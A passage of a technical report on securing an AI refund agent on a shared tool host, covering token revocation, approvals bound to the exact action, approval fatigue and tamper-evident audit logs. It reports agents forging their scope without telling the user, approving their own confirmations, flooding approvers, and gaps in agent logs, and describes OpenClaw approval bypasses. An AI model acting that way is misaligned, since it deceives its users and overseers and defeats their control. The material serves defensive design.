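MCP requires authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for clients that cannot keep a secret, such as applications on a phone. Each use returns a new refresh token and invalidates the old one. If a thief and the real client both present the same token, the server detects the second use and can cancel every token in the series. A client that runs on a server should instead have to prove its identity whenever it refreshes. Token exchange normally returns no refresh token, since the host can repeat the exchange while the employee's login is valid.

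Deleting a credential from the host does not by itself cancel it. Composio's API has an option that asks the outside service to revoke the token when a customer deletes a connection, but it is off by default. During the May incident, the company revoked tokens across about 100 applications but could not revoke some of them. Google, for instance, refused to revoke tokens for applications that a customer's administrator had approved for the whole company. Owners also had to replace most API keys themselves. Composio asked more than 50 outside providers to cancel the credentials it could not. Its bulletin advised customers to rotate credentials rather than only delete them.

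Changing a password is no substitute for revoking stolen OAuth tokens, which survive password resets, according to Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026), an opinion piece that compares the Composio breach with another. Jones and colleagues treat a token exchange as a single event, so revoking the employee's token does not revoke a refund token that the host obtained with it, unless the authorization server has its own mechanism for that.

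### When an employee leaves during a job

Suppose employee 17 leaves Acme at noon, halfway through a batch of 200 refunds that the agent is processing on their behalf. Acme disables the employee's login at once. What still works depends on the credential:

| What remains | When it stops by itself | What someone has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A refund token issued at 11:59 | 12:04 | Nothing |
| The access token for the tool host | When it expires, perhaps at 13:00 | Check its status before each refund |
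| A refresh token | Possibly months later | Acme revokes it |
| A mailbox connection the employee approved | Possibly never | Acme revokes it at the mail provider |
| An API key the employee pasted in | Possibly never | Acme replaces it |
| The rest of the batch | When it needs a new token | A manager adopts or cancels it |

Token exchange helps here because the host needs a new token for every refund. If Acme's authorization server checks the employee's status at each exchange, the batch stops within five minutes, even though the host's own token is valid until one o'clock. With a fixed API key, the batch would finish.

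The host should then pause the job and keep a list of the refunds it has already paid. A manager who wants to finish the batch should restart it under their own authority, so that no refunds are issued under the authority of someone who has left. Shared agents need a different rule. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called VERA that records delegations as a graph. When one person's grant ends, a shared agent stays available as long as at least one independent grant supports it.

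### A one-year key and a five-minute token

Suppose a thief copies a credential at a random moment during its lifetime and can send one refund request a second. Acme's three subsidiaries have 20,000 orders in total.

| Leaked credential | Average time left | Refunds the thief can request |
|---|---|---|
| One-year key for all orders | 182.5 days | All 20,000, in under six hours |
| Five-minute token for all orders | 2.5 minutes | About 150 |
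| Five-minute token for order A-1041 | 2.5 minutes | One, to the customer's own account |

The key is exposed about 105,000 times as long as either token. But a thief with the key needs only six hours, so replacing it every month would hardly help. A loss of 150 refunds is still large. The third row shows why the token should name the order and the payee as well as expire quickly.

A theft in 2025 shows how long stolen tokens can stay useful. Drift, a chat agent made by the company Salesloft, held tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker used stolen tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August, and that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of them on 20 August. Google put the number of potentially affected organisations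 at more than 700, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI* (2025). Salesloft's notice on 20 August asked customers to reconnect their accounts but did not mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

Over twelve days, a thief who had only five-minute access tokens would have had to keep stealing new ones. But the Drift attacker had stolen refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens, so short access-token lifetimes would not have helped. The attacker also searched the exported records for passwords and cloud keys, so Acme's staff should not paste credentials into order notes or support tickets.

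Expiry reduces how many stolen tokens thieves can use. ID.nl's *AI-account gehackt via sessietokens* describes a study in which the login company Okta examined stolen browser data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. Of 561 session tokens for Anthropic's services, 164 (29%) had not yet expired.

Thefts of stored credentials have continued. Trend Micro traces a breach at the hosting company Vercel, disclosed in April 2026, to Google Workspace tokens stolen through the AI vendor Context.ai. In October, attackers broke into a console where users of the coding tool OpenCode kept their AI model keys. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports charges on users' accounts, the largest over 1,000 dollars. A spending limit at the model provider would cap such losses. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose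 Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported three more breached companies in November.

### What an operator can use today

Delegated authority for employees is the most advanced part, because businesses already use MCP's ID-JAG extension for company logins. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, that Anthropic has built it into Claude, and that companies including Atlassian, Canva and Figma accept it on their servers.

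The next step, from the tool host to the service behind it, is less settled. In May, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) described an open request for MCP to support token exchange on a user's behalf, and found that companies were improvising in the meantime. Three IETF drafts from 2026 address gaps in the standards used above:

- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes one consistent way to write the `act` claim when an agent acts for a person.
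- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add rules for preserving and verifying the chain of actors across several exchanges.
- IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) lets a service that refuses a request return the authorization details it needs, which the client can then request.

The first two are the work of individuals and companies, without the working-group backing that ID-JAG has.

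Payment tools are further ahead than other tools in tying authority to a single transaction. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission as a signed mandate, bound by a hash to the transaction's contents. OpenAI and Stripe have a protocol for checkout by agents, and Visa has one that identifies agents to merchants. These protocols cover purchases, whereas Acme's agent issues refunds. The operator can already authorize a refund by combining token exchange with Rich Authorization Requests, but it has to ask each tenant whether its authorization server supports both. If the server does not, the tenant can still use the broker with a separate key that its payment provider limits to refunds up to a fixed amount.

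## Getting remote approval that is bound to the exact action

Acme's authorization server will issue a refund token for order A-1041, 480 euros and one bank account if its rules allow the refund, even if an injected instruction suggested it. The token therefore does not show that Acme wants to pay. The manager has to decide that, usually from a phone, and the host has to receive the answer in a form that the agent could not have produced itself.

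### Why a "yes" in the chat proves little

The easiest way to get remote approval is to have the agent post a question in a chat thread, such as "Refund 480 euros on order A-1041? Reply yes to continue", and wait for a reply. But an agent following an injected instruction can post that question and then request a different refund. The agent may also be able to answer its own question, and anyone else in the thread can answer it too. Even if the manager replies "yes", the reply does not identify a specific tool call, so the host cannot tell whether the manager approved 480 euros or 4,800.

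*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. The paper cites a red-team study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner. In another case, the agent gave administrative access to someone who had changed their display name to the owner's.

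An approval can come from outside the agent without being bound to the exact action. The agent cannot answer a message sent to the manager's phone, but if the agent writes the text, the manager is approving the agent's description of the refund. A one-time code from an authenticator app also comes from outside the agent, but it contains nothing about the refund, so whoever receives the code can use it for a different call.

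### What a sound approval needs

| Requirement | What could happen to the refund without it |
|---|---|
| The host authenticates the approver and checks their tenant | Someone at Birch approves Acme's refund |
| The answer travels over a channel the agent cannot write to | The agent answers its own question |
| Trusted software builds the display from the real call | The manager reads about one refund and approves another |
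| The approval covers every argument and the target service | An approval for 480 euros releases 4,800, or pays another account |
| The approval works once | The customer gets the refund twice |
| The approval expires | A forgotten approval pays for an order that has since changed |
| The host limits how many requests an agent can raise | The manager approves the thirtieth request to make them stop |

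Kodathala and colleagues model an agent that acts for one user, so they do not need the tenant check in the first row. A shared host does need it, and the tenant has to come from the approver's verified login.

### Payment codes, passkeys and decoupled login

European payment law dealt with the same problem earlier. A bank that accepts any valid code cannot tell which payment the customer meant to approve. Article 5 of *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* therefore requires dynamic linking. The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both, so that changing either one invalidates it.

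The rule also covers batches. The European Banking Authority (EBA) notes in a published Q&A that the code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees, and a batch file may contain thousands of accounts. Acme's manager could approve the overnight refunds this way, once for the whole list instead of 200 times. The manager will not read 200 account numbers, so the display should start with the total and any account that Acme has never paid before.

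WebAuthn, a web standard for logging in without a password, supplies the signature. The manager's phone creates a key pair called a passkey, keeps the private key and gives the website the public one. To log the manager in, the website sends a random challenge, which the phone signs together with the website's address, usually after checking a fingerprint or a face. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature, but nobody can use earlier signatures to forge a new one. If the challenge contains a hash of the refund, an ordinary passkey login also signs the refund. However, the phone's passkey prompt does not display the challenge, so the manager has to rely on the web page to show the correct refund.

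OpenID's backchannel authentication (CIBA) lets one person start a request on one device and another person approve it on a different one. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, separate the consumption device, where somebody uses the service, from the authentication device, where the user logs in and consents. In Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow*, the service sends a request directly to the login provider and immediately receives a transaction identifier. The user then authenticates on a phone while the service repeatedly checks with the provider for the result. OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* adapts the flow to payments, such as one at a shop terminal where the payer has no browser. ConnectID's profile (2026) requires each request to include a human-readable statement of purpose.

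CIBA suits Acme because Acme's own login provider contacts the manager. If CIBA is combined with Rich Authorization Requests, the provider can show the manager the order, amount and account and put the same details in the token. Kodathala and colleagues object that this produces a bearer token, not the manager's signature over the details, and that the details come from the service requesting approval. The second objection matters less here because the host makes the request and the agent cannot alter it. An operator should use CIBA where the tenant's provider supports it, and a passkey signature where the tenant may later have to prove to an outsider what the manager approved.

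### From the tool call to the payment

Kodathala and colleagues built an open-source gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) that uses passkeys. Adapted to Acme's refund, the process runs as follows:

1. The agent calls `issue_refund` with the order number and 480 euros. The host verifies the token, confirms that the order belongs to Acme, and takes the account number from the order record.
2. Acme's policy requires approval for this amount, so the host writes a canonical description of the call and stores it. "Canonical" means that the same content always produces the same bytes.
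3. The host computes the description's digest, a short value that changes if any character changes. The agent receives only an approval identifier.
4. The manager opens the approval page on the phone and logs in. The page builds a card from the stored description.
5. The manager taps "approve", and the phone signs a challenge that contains the digest.
6. The host checks the signature against the manager's registered key. It also checks that the signature came from the right page and that the manager may approve refunds of this size for Acme.
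7. The agent repeats its call with the approval identifier. The host marks the approval as used and then carries out the stored call.

The canonical description could look like this, with the fields in alphabetical order and the amount in cents:

```json
{
  "account": "DE02100100109307118603",
  "agent": "acme-refund-agent",
  "amount_cents": 48000,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "expires": 1796467500,
  "issued": 1796466900,
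  "order": "A-1041",
  "requested_by": "employee-17",
  "target": "https://refunds.acme.example",
  "tenant": "acme",
  "tool": "issue_refund"
}
```

ASU removes the spaces and line breaks, following a standard for canonical JSON, and then computes two hashes:

```text
digest    = SHA-256(description)
challenge = SHA-256({approval id, digest, grant, random number, version tag})
```

The second hash also covers a JSON object with named fields. If ASU joined the values into one string, two different combinations could produce the same string, and one signature would be valid for both. The `grant` field is empty unless the manager also allows similar actions in future.

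The card on the phone uses only values from the stored description:

```text
REFUND  480.00 EUR
To      DE02 1001 0010 9307 1186 03
Order   A-1041, Acme
Via     refunds.acme.example
Asked by employee-17, using acme-refund-agent
Valid until 10:45 UTC
```

In step 7, the host executes its own copy. If the agent sends a different amount with the identifier, the digest does not match and the host refuses the call. The host should take any details it puts into the refund token from the same copy. Because the host marks the approval as used before it pays, a crash between the two steps leaves the refund unpaid rather than paid twice. The host should also recheck the order just before paying, because Acme may have refunded the customer some other way while the manager was deciding.

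ASU can also issue standing permissions for "similar" actions. These let the amount vary up to a cap and let some of the text vary, but never the recipient, and they expire and have a maximum number of uses. They would hardly help Acme, whose refunds nearly all go to different accounts. A policy that requires approval only above a certain amount has to add small refunds together, since ten payments of 48 euros cost Acme as much as one of 480. By default, ASU requires a fresh approval after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes.

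Acme has to trust whoever serves the approval page, because they could show the manager one refund and have the phone sign another. On a rented service, the operator serves the page. Acme can avoid trusting the operator for this step by serving the page from its own domain and having its refund service verify the manager's signature before paying. Even if it does neither, the signature still protects Acme from the agent and from Birch.

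### Enrolling phones and removing approvers

A passkey proves only that whoever enrolled it has approved something. If the host accepts the first key registered in the manager's name, an agent can register its own key before the manager does and then approve its own refunds. ASU therefore requires a one-time token, delivered outside the agent's channels, to register a first passkey. On a shared host, Acme's administrator should hand out these tokens, for example in person or through Acme's internal login system. The operator's support staff should not issue them on request, because they have no good way to recognise Acme's manager by phone.

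Replacing a lost phone raises the same problem and gives an impostor an easier route. The host should treat a replacement like a first enrolment, with a new token from Acme, and cancel the old key at once.

When a manager leaves, Acme has to remove their authority to approve as well as their login. The host should check that authority when the signature arrives and again when it executes the call, because the manager may leave in between. Pending requests should move to another approver as new requests, and standing permissions that the manager granted should end. With CIBA, much of this happens automatically, because Acme's provider no longer authenticates the manager.

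Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes a flaw in which OpenClaw could treat an empty approver list as permission, so a sender without the normal authorisation could settle a pending approval if they knew its identifier. If Acme's only approver resigns, the host must therefore refuse every large refund until Acme names another.

### Bindings that OpenClaw's approvals lacked

In 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers fixed several flaws in which approving a shell command did not cover everything that mattered. These approvals were never a boundary between tenants, but the fixes are a useful checklist for Acme's host because each one adds something that must not change between the approval and the action. The table draws on entries in OSV, such as *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* (2026), and in GitLab's advisory database, such as *OpenClaw's system.run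 approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026).

| Missing from the approval | What has to hold when the command runs | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approver's permission | The person who answers may approve, whichever way the answer arrives | 2026.2.2 | GitLab |
| The machine | The command runs on the machine that the approval names | 2026.2.23 | OSV |
| The exact command text | The program that runs is the one in the prompt | 2026.2.25 | OSV |
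| The environment | The settings that the program inherits have not changed | 2026.2.26 | OSV |
| The script's contents | The script file matches a copy taken at approval | 2026.3.8 | GitLab |
| The list of approvers | A chat reply counts only if its sender is on the list | 2026.3.28 | OSV |
| The end of a long command | The prompt hides no part of what will run | 2026.5.18 | GitLab |

The first script fix, on 7 March, covered shell scripts and a few interpreters. A review the next day found that scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript, were still unprotected, and the maintainers completed the fix on 9 March. A list of special cases will usually miss one. Acme's refund avoids the problem because its description contains the whole action, whereas a shell command refers to files that can change. If Acme wants approval for a script, the description should include a hash of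 the file.

Since the environment fix, an approval covers the command's arguments, its working directory, the agent, the session and a hash of the environment. OpenClaw refuses to run the command if any of these is missing or different. The maintainers consider the practical exposure low because few people used the affected setup.

The flaws in checking the approver matter more on a shared host. One let a client with permission only to write messages settle an approval through a chat command, although the direct route checked for the right permission. GCVE's *OpenClaw authorization bypass* (2026) notes that this mainly affects setups in which several clients hold tokens with different permissions, as Acme's staff do. Another flaw let someone who could approve shell commands also approve plugin actions, according to GitLab. The refund host should check the approver's permission in the code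 that releases the payment, so that every route goes through the same check.

OpenClaw's prompts have since improved. Kodathala and colleagues read the code of the October release and found that its prompt reveals invisible characters, limits length and hides secrets. They used it as their good example of display among the designs they examined.

### Confirmation in the Model Context Protocol

MCP has its own way to ask a person a question during a tool call. Since July 2026, a server may ask only while it is processing a request from the client, so every prompt traces back to something that the user or the agent started (Model Context Protocol counts this among the changes of that revision). The exchange follows a pattern defined in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026):

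1. The client calls a tool.
2. The server replies that it needs more input, and attaches a question and the request state, its sealed notes on the unfinished call. The first request ends here.
3. The client shows the question to the user and collects the answer.
4. The client sends the same call again as a new request, with the answer and the unchanged state.
5. The server opens the state, checks it and finishes the call.

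Any copy of the server that holds the right key can handle the second request. In the official Python library, which Model Context Protocol's *request_state* documents, the server encrypts the state and seals several claims into it:

| Sealed claim | What the server refuses |
|---|---|
| Issue time and expiry, ten minutes apart by default | State that arrives too late |
| Method, target and a digest of the arguments | State attached to a different call |
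| Audience, normally the server's name | State from another service that has the same key |
| Principal, from the client, issuer and subject in the token | State that another user sends back |

Two of the library's defaults can cause problems on a shared host. If the connection is unauthenticated, the library seals no principal, so the fourth check does nothing. Unless the operator supplies a key, each server process creates its own, so a retry fails if it reaches another copy of the server. Operators can fix this by sharing a key between copies, but they should not share it between Acme's cell and Birch's. If the two cells share both a key and a server name, the audience check cannot tell them apart, leaving only the principal check.

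The seal proves that the state is unaltered and belongs to this call and this user, but not that a person answered. The answer is outside the seal because the client adds it before retrying. A modified client, or one that lets the model fill in forms, can send "accept" when nobody has looked at the question. The sealed principal is also the employee whose token the client carries, so at best the employee has confirmed their own request without the manager's involvement.

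The approval prompt may include little information about the call. When Kodathala and colleagues tested the library, it forwarded the server's message unchanged, and two payments of very different sizes produced identical prompts. A careful developer can write an accurate message, but the protocol does not check the message against the call.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes a second mode for sensitive interactions, in which the server sends a link for the user to open in a browser. What the user types there does not pass through the client. But "accept" then means only that the user agreed to open the link, so the server has to find out separately whether the user finished the interaction. The link must not log in whoever opens it, or a malicious client could use it to impersonate the user.

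For the manager's approval, the host can combine this pattern with the phone. It answers the refund call with request state and no question, which MCP permits, and the manager decides on the phone before the client tries again. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a choice between putting the data in the state and putting in a reference to data on the server. The refund needs a reference, because the host already stores the description and has to record when somebody uses the approval. The seal doesn't stop a client from sending the same valid state twice within ten minutes, and MCP leaves enforcement of single use to the server.

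Clients may retry immediately, so the host should limit how often they do. Some clients do not support these exchanges, and Körbächer advises refusing their requests cleanly. If the host let them proceed without approval, users could bypass the manager by using an outdated client.

### How the design performed in tests

Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that none exist, over any number of sessions. The model gives the attacker full control of the agent. All 53 statements they tested had the expected result. The main ones say that a payment runs only if the person approved that exact payment, and at most once for each approval. Most of the proofs rest on one or more of three assumptions:

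- The person decides from the card's trusted fields, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the device's owner can enrol the first key.
- The page shows the card that matches the challenge.

When the team removed any one of them, Tamarin found an attack. No software can guarantee the first. For Acme, the second depends on enrolment, and the third depends on who serves the page.

They also measured what each part of the design contributes. They ran 27,108 trials with a scripted, fully compromised agent and replayed 609 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Simulated approvers replaced people. Attacks that changed or reused an action after approval always succeeded when the approval covered only a session, but never succeeded against ASU. This is the most dependable result because it does not depend on anyone paying attention.

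Display matters when the agent lies about what it is doing. The comparison below sets a card with the agent's own wording against ASU's card, and the last two rows use 15 current language models as approvers:

| Measurement | Agent's wording | Card built from the call |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, approver compares the card with the task | 54% | 3% |
| Successful attacks, approver believes any text from the agent | 54% | 54%, or 5% without the agent's text |
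| Attacks that the language models refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that the language models refused | 0% | 16% |

The remaining 3% in the first row were actions that the policy allowed without asking. The manager's card above has no note from the agent because of the result in the second row. ASU shows such a note in a collapsed box marked as untrusted. The language models ignored the note, but a busy manager might not.

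The 16% refusal rate for harmless requests is inflated because the test messages contained placeholder text where a real report or email would be. The models gave the placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, they would have refused about 2% of the harmless requests. A real card could still provoke unnecessary refusals, because it gives the approver more details to question.

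Moving the confirmation to a phone made no measurable difference. A trusted confirmation on the agent's own machine did as well in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and the other three differed because of standing permissions. But no experiment attacked the machine's display, so the tests could not have shown a benefit. The argument for a second device is that it keeps working after an attacker takes over the first. At Acme, the agent's machine belongs to the operator and the manager is somewhere else, so the manager has to approve on another device anyway.

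Flooding the approver with requests remains effective. Without limits, it always succeeded against a simulated approver who sometimes misses details. ASU allows one open request per session and three per user, merges duplicates, and locks out a session after three refusals, and flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. A simple calculation shows why limits help but do not solve the problem. If the manager wrongly approves one bad request in twenty, and each decision is independent:

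```text
 3 requests:  1 - 0.95^3   = 14%
30 requests:  1 - 0.95^30  = 79%
```

On a shared host, the limits should also apply to each tenant and each approver, and Birch's agents should have no way to send a request to Acme's manager.

Most existing agent frameworks would not pass these tests without extra work. The team could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms, and in four of them the action could change after approval. None of the seven they tested for flooding limited it, and by their reading none of the ten frameworks they audited produces a record an outsider can verify. Every attempt to change an approved action failed against Google's Agent Payments Protocol and the approval design in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. An operator could build on either one, but neither is complete. Microsoft's design, for example, leaves it to the host to limit requests.

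The study involved no human subjects, so it does not show whether a manager would read the card. The simulated approvers miss details at rates the team assumed, and the language model results show how automated reviewers behave.

### How often people approve without reading

The best evidence on how people handle approval prompts comes from software developers, whose coding agents ask for permission all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or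 more prompts.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment, with nothing of their own to lose. A manager about to spend Acme's money may be more careful, though perhaps not enough to offset the effect of 50 routine requests beforehand.

Developers describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most of the code their agents write, the share was 61%. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents reported the habit more often (70%) than those who had not (43%), and the difference remained after the team accounted for how much each person used agents.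 The survey relies on self-reports and cannot show causes, but it suggests that training Acme's managers about prompt injection would not be enough.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether rules written in advance protect people better than approving each action. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who set rules for categories such as spending or deleting blocked fewer of the seven than people who were asked to approve every action, by 20 percentage points. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then mostly said yes when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Eighteen prompts is too few to produce much fatigue, so the study is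 weak evidence of how a manager would respond in the middle of a long day.

The wording of the request matters too. *Approve What, Exactly?* did not test this with people, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without checking. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. People seem to look harder when a request gives them something they can judge, as a card showing an amount, an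 account and an order does for the manager.

Standing permissions should exist only where somebody at Acme has deliberately created them, and the host should not infer them from a manager's repeated approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. If the host turned ten quick approvals into a standing permission, it could make the manager's least careful decisions permanent.

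An automated reviewer could compare each card with the order record and reject a refund larger than the order before the manager sees it. Simple rules can do much of that without a model. Neither replaces the manager's answer, and Microsoft's design does not accept a model's output where it requires human approval.

The amount above which Acme requires approval determines how carefully the manager reads each card. With a 50-euro limit, the manager may see a hundred cards a day and stop reading them. With a 400-euro limit, there may be four, including the one for the 480-euro refund. Acme should set a limit that leaves only a handful of cards a day and use code to control smaller refunds, capping their daily total and blocking payments to any account that is not on the order.

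## Recording actions so that each tenant can check them

Suppose Acme complains, a week after the 480-euro refund, that nobody at the company asked for it. The operator's staff find the log entry "issue_refund succeeded" at 10:40. That doesn't settle the dispute, since Acme wants to know who asked for the refund, what permitted the call and whether its manager approved it. Acme also needs a reason to believe the answers, because the operator keeps the log and is one of the parties Acme may be blaming.

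### What a record has to answer

| Question | What to record | Who else can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Issuer and subject from the verified token | Acme's login system |
| Which agent and model acted? | Agent identity, software image, model version | The platform that started the agent, and the model provider |
| Under which credential and scope? | The token's identifier, scope and client key | Acme's authorization server |
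| With which arguments? | The call as the host executed it | The refund service |
| Who approved? | The approval's identifier, digest and signature | Anyone with the manager's public key |
| What did the policy decide? | Decision, rule and policy version | Anyone who applies the same rule to the recorded facts |
| What happened? | Result and payment reference | Acme's payment provider |

A record of the refund could look like this, with the hashes shortened:

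```json
{
  "seq": 88213,
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:40:03Z",
  "tenant": "acme",
  "user": "https://login.acme.example | employee-17",
  "agent": "acme-refund-agent",
  "workload": { "cell": "acme", "sandbox": "7f3a", "image": "sha256:5d0c..." },
  "model": { "version": "example-model-4", "provider_request": "req-60192" },
  "credential": {
    "token_id": "c41f09e2",
    "client_key": "sha256:b81e...",
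    "scope": "refund A-1041, 480.00 EUR"
  },
  "call": {
    "tool": "issue_refund", "order": "A-1041",
    "amount_cents": 48000, "account": "hmac:e07a..."
  },
  "approval": { "by": "manager-3", "digest": "sha256:17fa...", "signature": "..." },
  "policy": { "version": 12, "rule": "approval-above-400", "decision": "allow" },
  "result": { "status": "paid", "payment": "rf-20931" },
  "claimed_by_client": { "name": "acme-support", "trace_id": "4bf9..." },
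  "previous": "sha256:c3d2..."
}
```

The second-to-last group holds values that the client supplied and nobody verified. The model version is more reliable here because the operator's service calls the model provider and can copy the version from the reply. A tool host that serves somebody else's agent must rely on the version the client reports. The record holds only the token's identifier, so someone who steals the log does not get the token.

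Published lists of the minimum fields to record differ on whether they include a call's arguments. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires seven fields: the agent, the person it acts for, the resource, the action and decision, the time with a correlation identifier, any risk assessment, and any revocation. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that this list omits the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient. A payment record without the account number would look the same whether the money went to the customer or to an attacker. The list for MCP in *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) includes the arguments, the rule behind each decision, every handle the call used, and the result of the ownership check.

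The log that Baig and colleagues built records which tables a database query touched but not the filter it applied. If Acme's manager asks about Retail's orders and the agent reads Export's instead, the log entry looks the same as a correct one. The host should therefore also record which tenants each query covered.

The gateway also has to record the calls it refuses, because they never reach the tool. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds hashes of the documents the agent retrieved before it acted. Acme could use these hashes to find the invoice that carried a hidden instruction. The paper does not record the model's reasoning, which varies between model versions and may be confidential.

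### Why a log can blame the wrong party

Baig and colleagues found an attribution error in their log when they compared tool designs. Each trial had a session file that set which hotels were in scope for the tool server, and all the files were in one directory. Some agents called the server with another trial's file. The server logged each call under the trial named in the file, so one Claude trial that had leaked nothing appeared to have obeyed an injected instruction. The team found the misattributed entries by their timestamps, since all of a trial's own calls fell within a few minutes. They conclude that a log that identifies callers by the credential they present will attribute a call to whoever the credential names, even if someone else made it, and that most production logs work this way.

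If a thief uses employee 17's token, a log of that kind will name employee 17. To be useful in a dispute, the record needs evidence that a thief does not obtain along with the token:

| Evidence | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of key possession, by DPoP or mutual TLS | The sender held the client's private key | An attacker who controls the client |
| Sandbox identity, issued by the platform | The cell and program that sent the call | An operator who issues a false identity |
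| The scope in force at the call | A credential that somebody has altered | Who altered it |
| The manager's signature over the refund | The manager's own device approved these details | Whether the manager read them |

The third row also comes from the hotel trials, where twelve agents forged their scope without telling the user. The team's first detector looked for unfamiliar session files and found only five. The other seven had overwritten the file they were given, so its name had not changed. The team found all twelve by comparing the scope in force at each call.

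The host can also use these fields to stop an action. If a token names an Acme employee but the sandbox identity names Birch's cell, the host should refuse the call and record it. When an injected instruction steers Acme's own agent, however, every identity in the record is correct. The record can show what the agent had read and whether the manager approved, but the identities alone cannot show whether the employee or the attacker wanted the action.

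### The agent and the tool should not write the authoritative log

Software can unintentionally leave gaps in its own log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the program refused the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor its refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, the records lacked calls the model had made and showed no sign of a gap.

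Without a second account to compare against, a reader can't reliably tell whether a log has been changed. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and gave them, along with unaltered records, to three language models. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered records. An AI reviewer reading the agent's log for Acme would probably miss many of the changes.

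Dai and colleagues placed a logger outside the agent to record all traffic with the model and every process the agent started. They compared this log with the agent's own record, looking for events that appeared in only one of them. On 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, this found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on clean records. This is strong evidence for keeping a second record outside the agent, although the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes and the team assumed an honest operator.

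A tool can also mislead its caller. In another of their tests, the software changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the record. In all 11 affected runs, the log of model traffic showed the false pass, and only the exit code of the test process revealed the failure. If the refund tool falsely reports "paid", the host's log will likewise contain the error, which will go unnoticed until somebody compares the log with the payment provider's records.

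The host's gateway should therefore write the authoritative entries through a separate logging service that only lets it append. It should write one entry before it forwards the refund and another when the reply arrives, so that a crash in between leaves a visible unfinished action. If the logging service is down, the gateway should refuse refunds. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), each service also records the request as it received it, regardless of what the agent reported.

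### How a hash chain exposes a change

A separate writer keeps the agent from falsifying the log, but somebody with access to the storage could still edit it later. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry's content and the previous entry's hash, so a change to one entry alters every hash after it. A toy hash function makes this easy to check by hand:

```text
hash = (17 × previous hash + amount) mod 1000, starting from 0
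```

| Entry | Amount | Hash | Hash if somebody changes entry 2 to 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval, order A-1041 | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| 2. Refund, order A-1041 | 480 | 640 | 960 |
| 3. Refund, order A-1042 | 35 | 915 | 355 |
| 4. Refund, order A-1043 | 120 | 675 | 155 |

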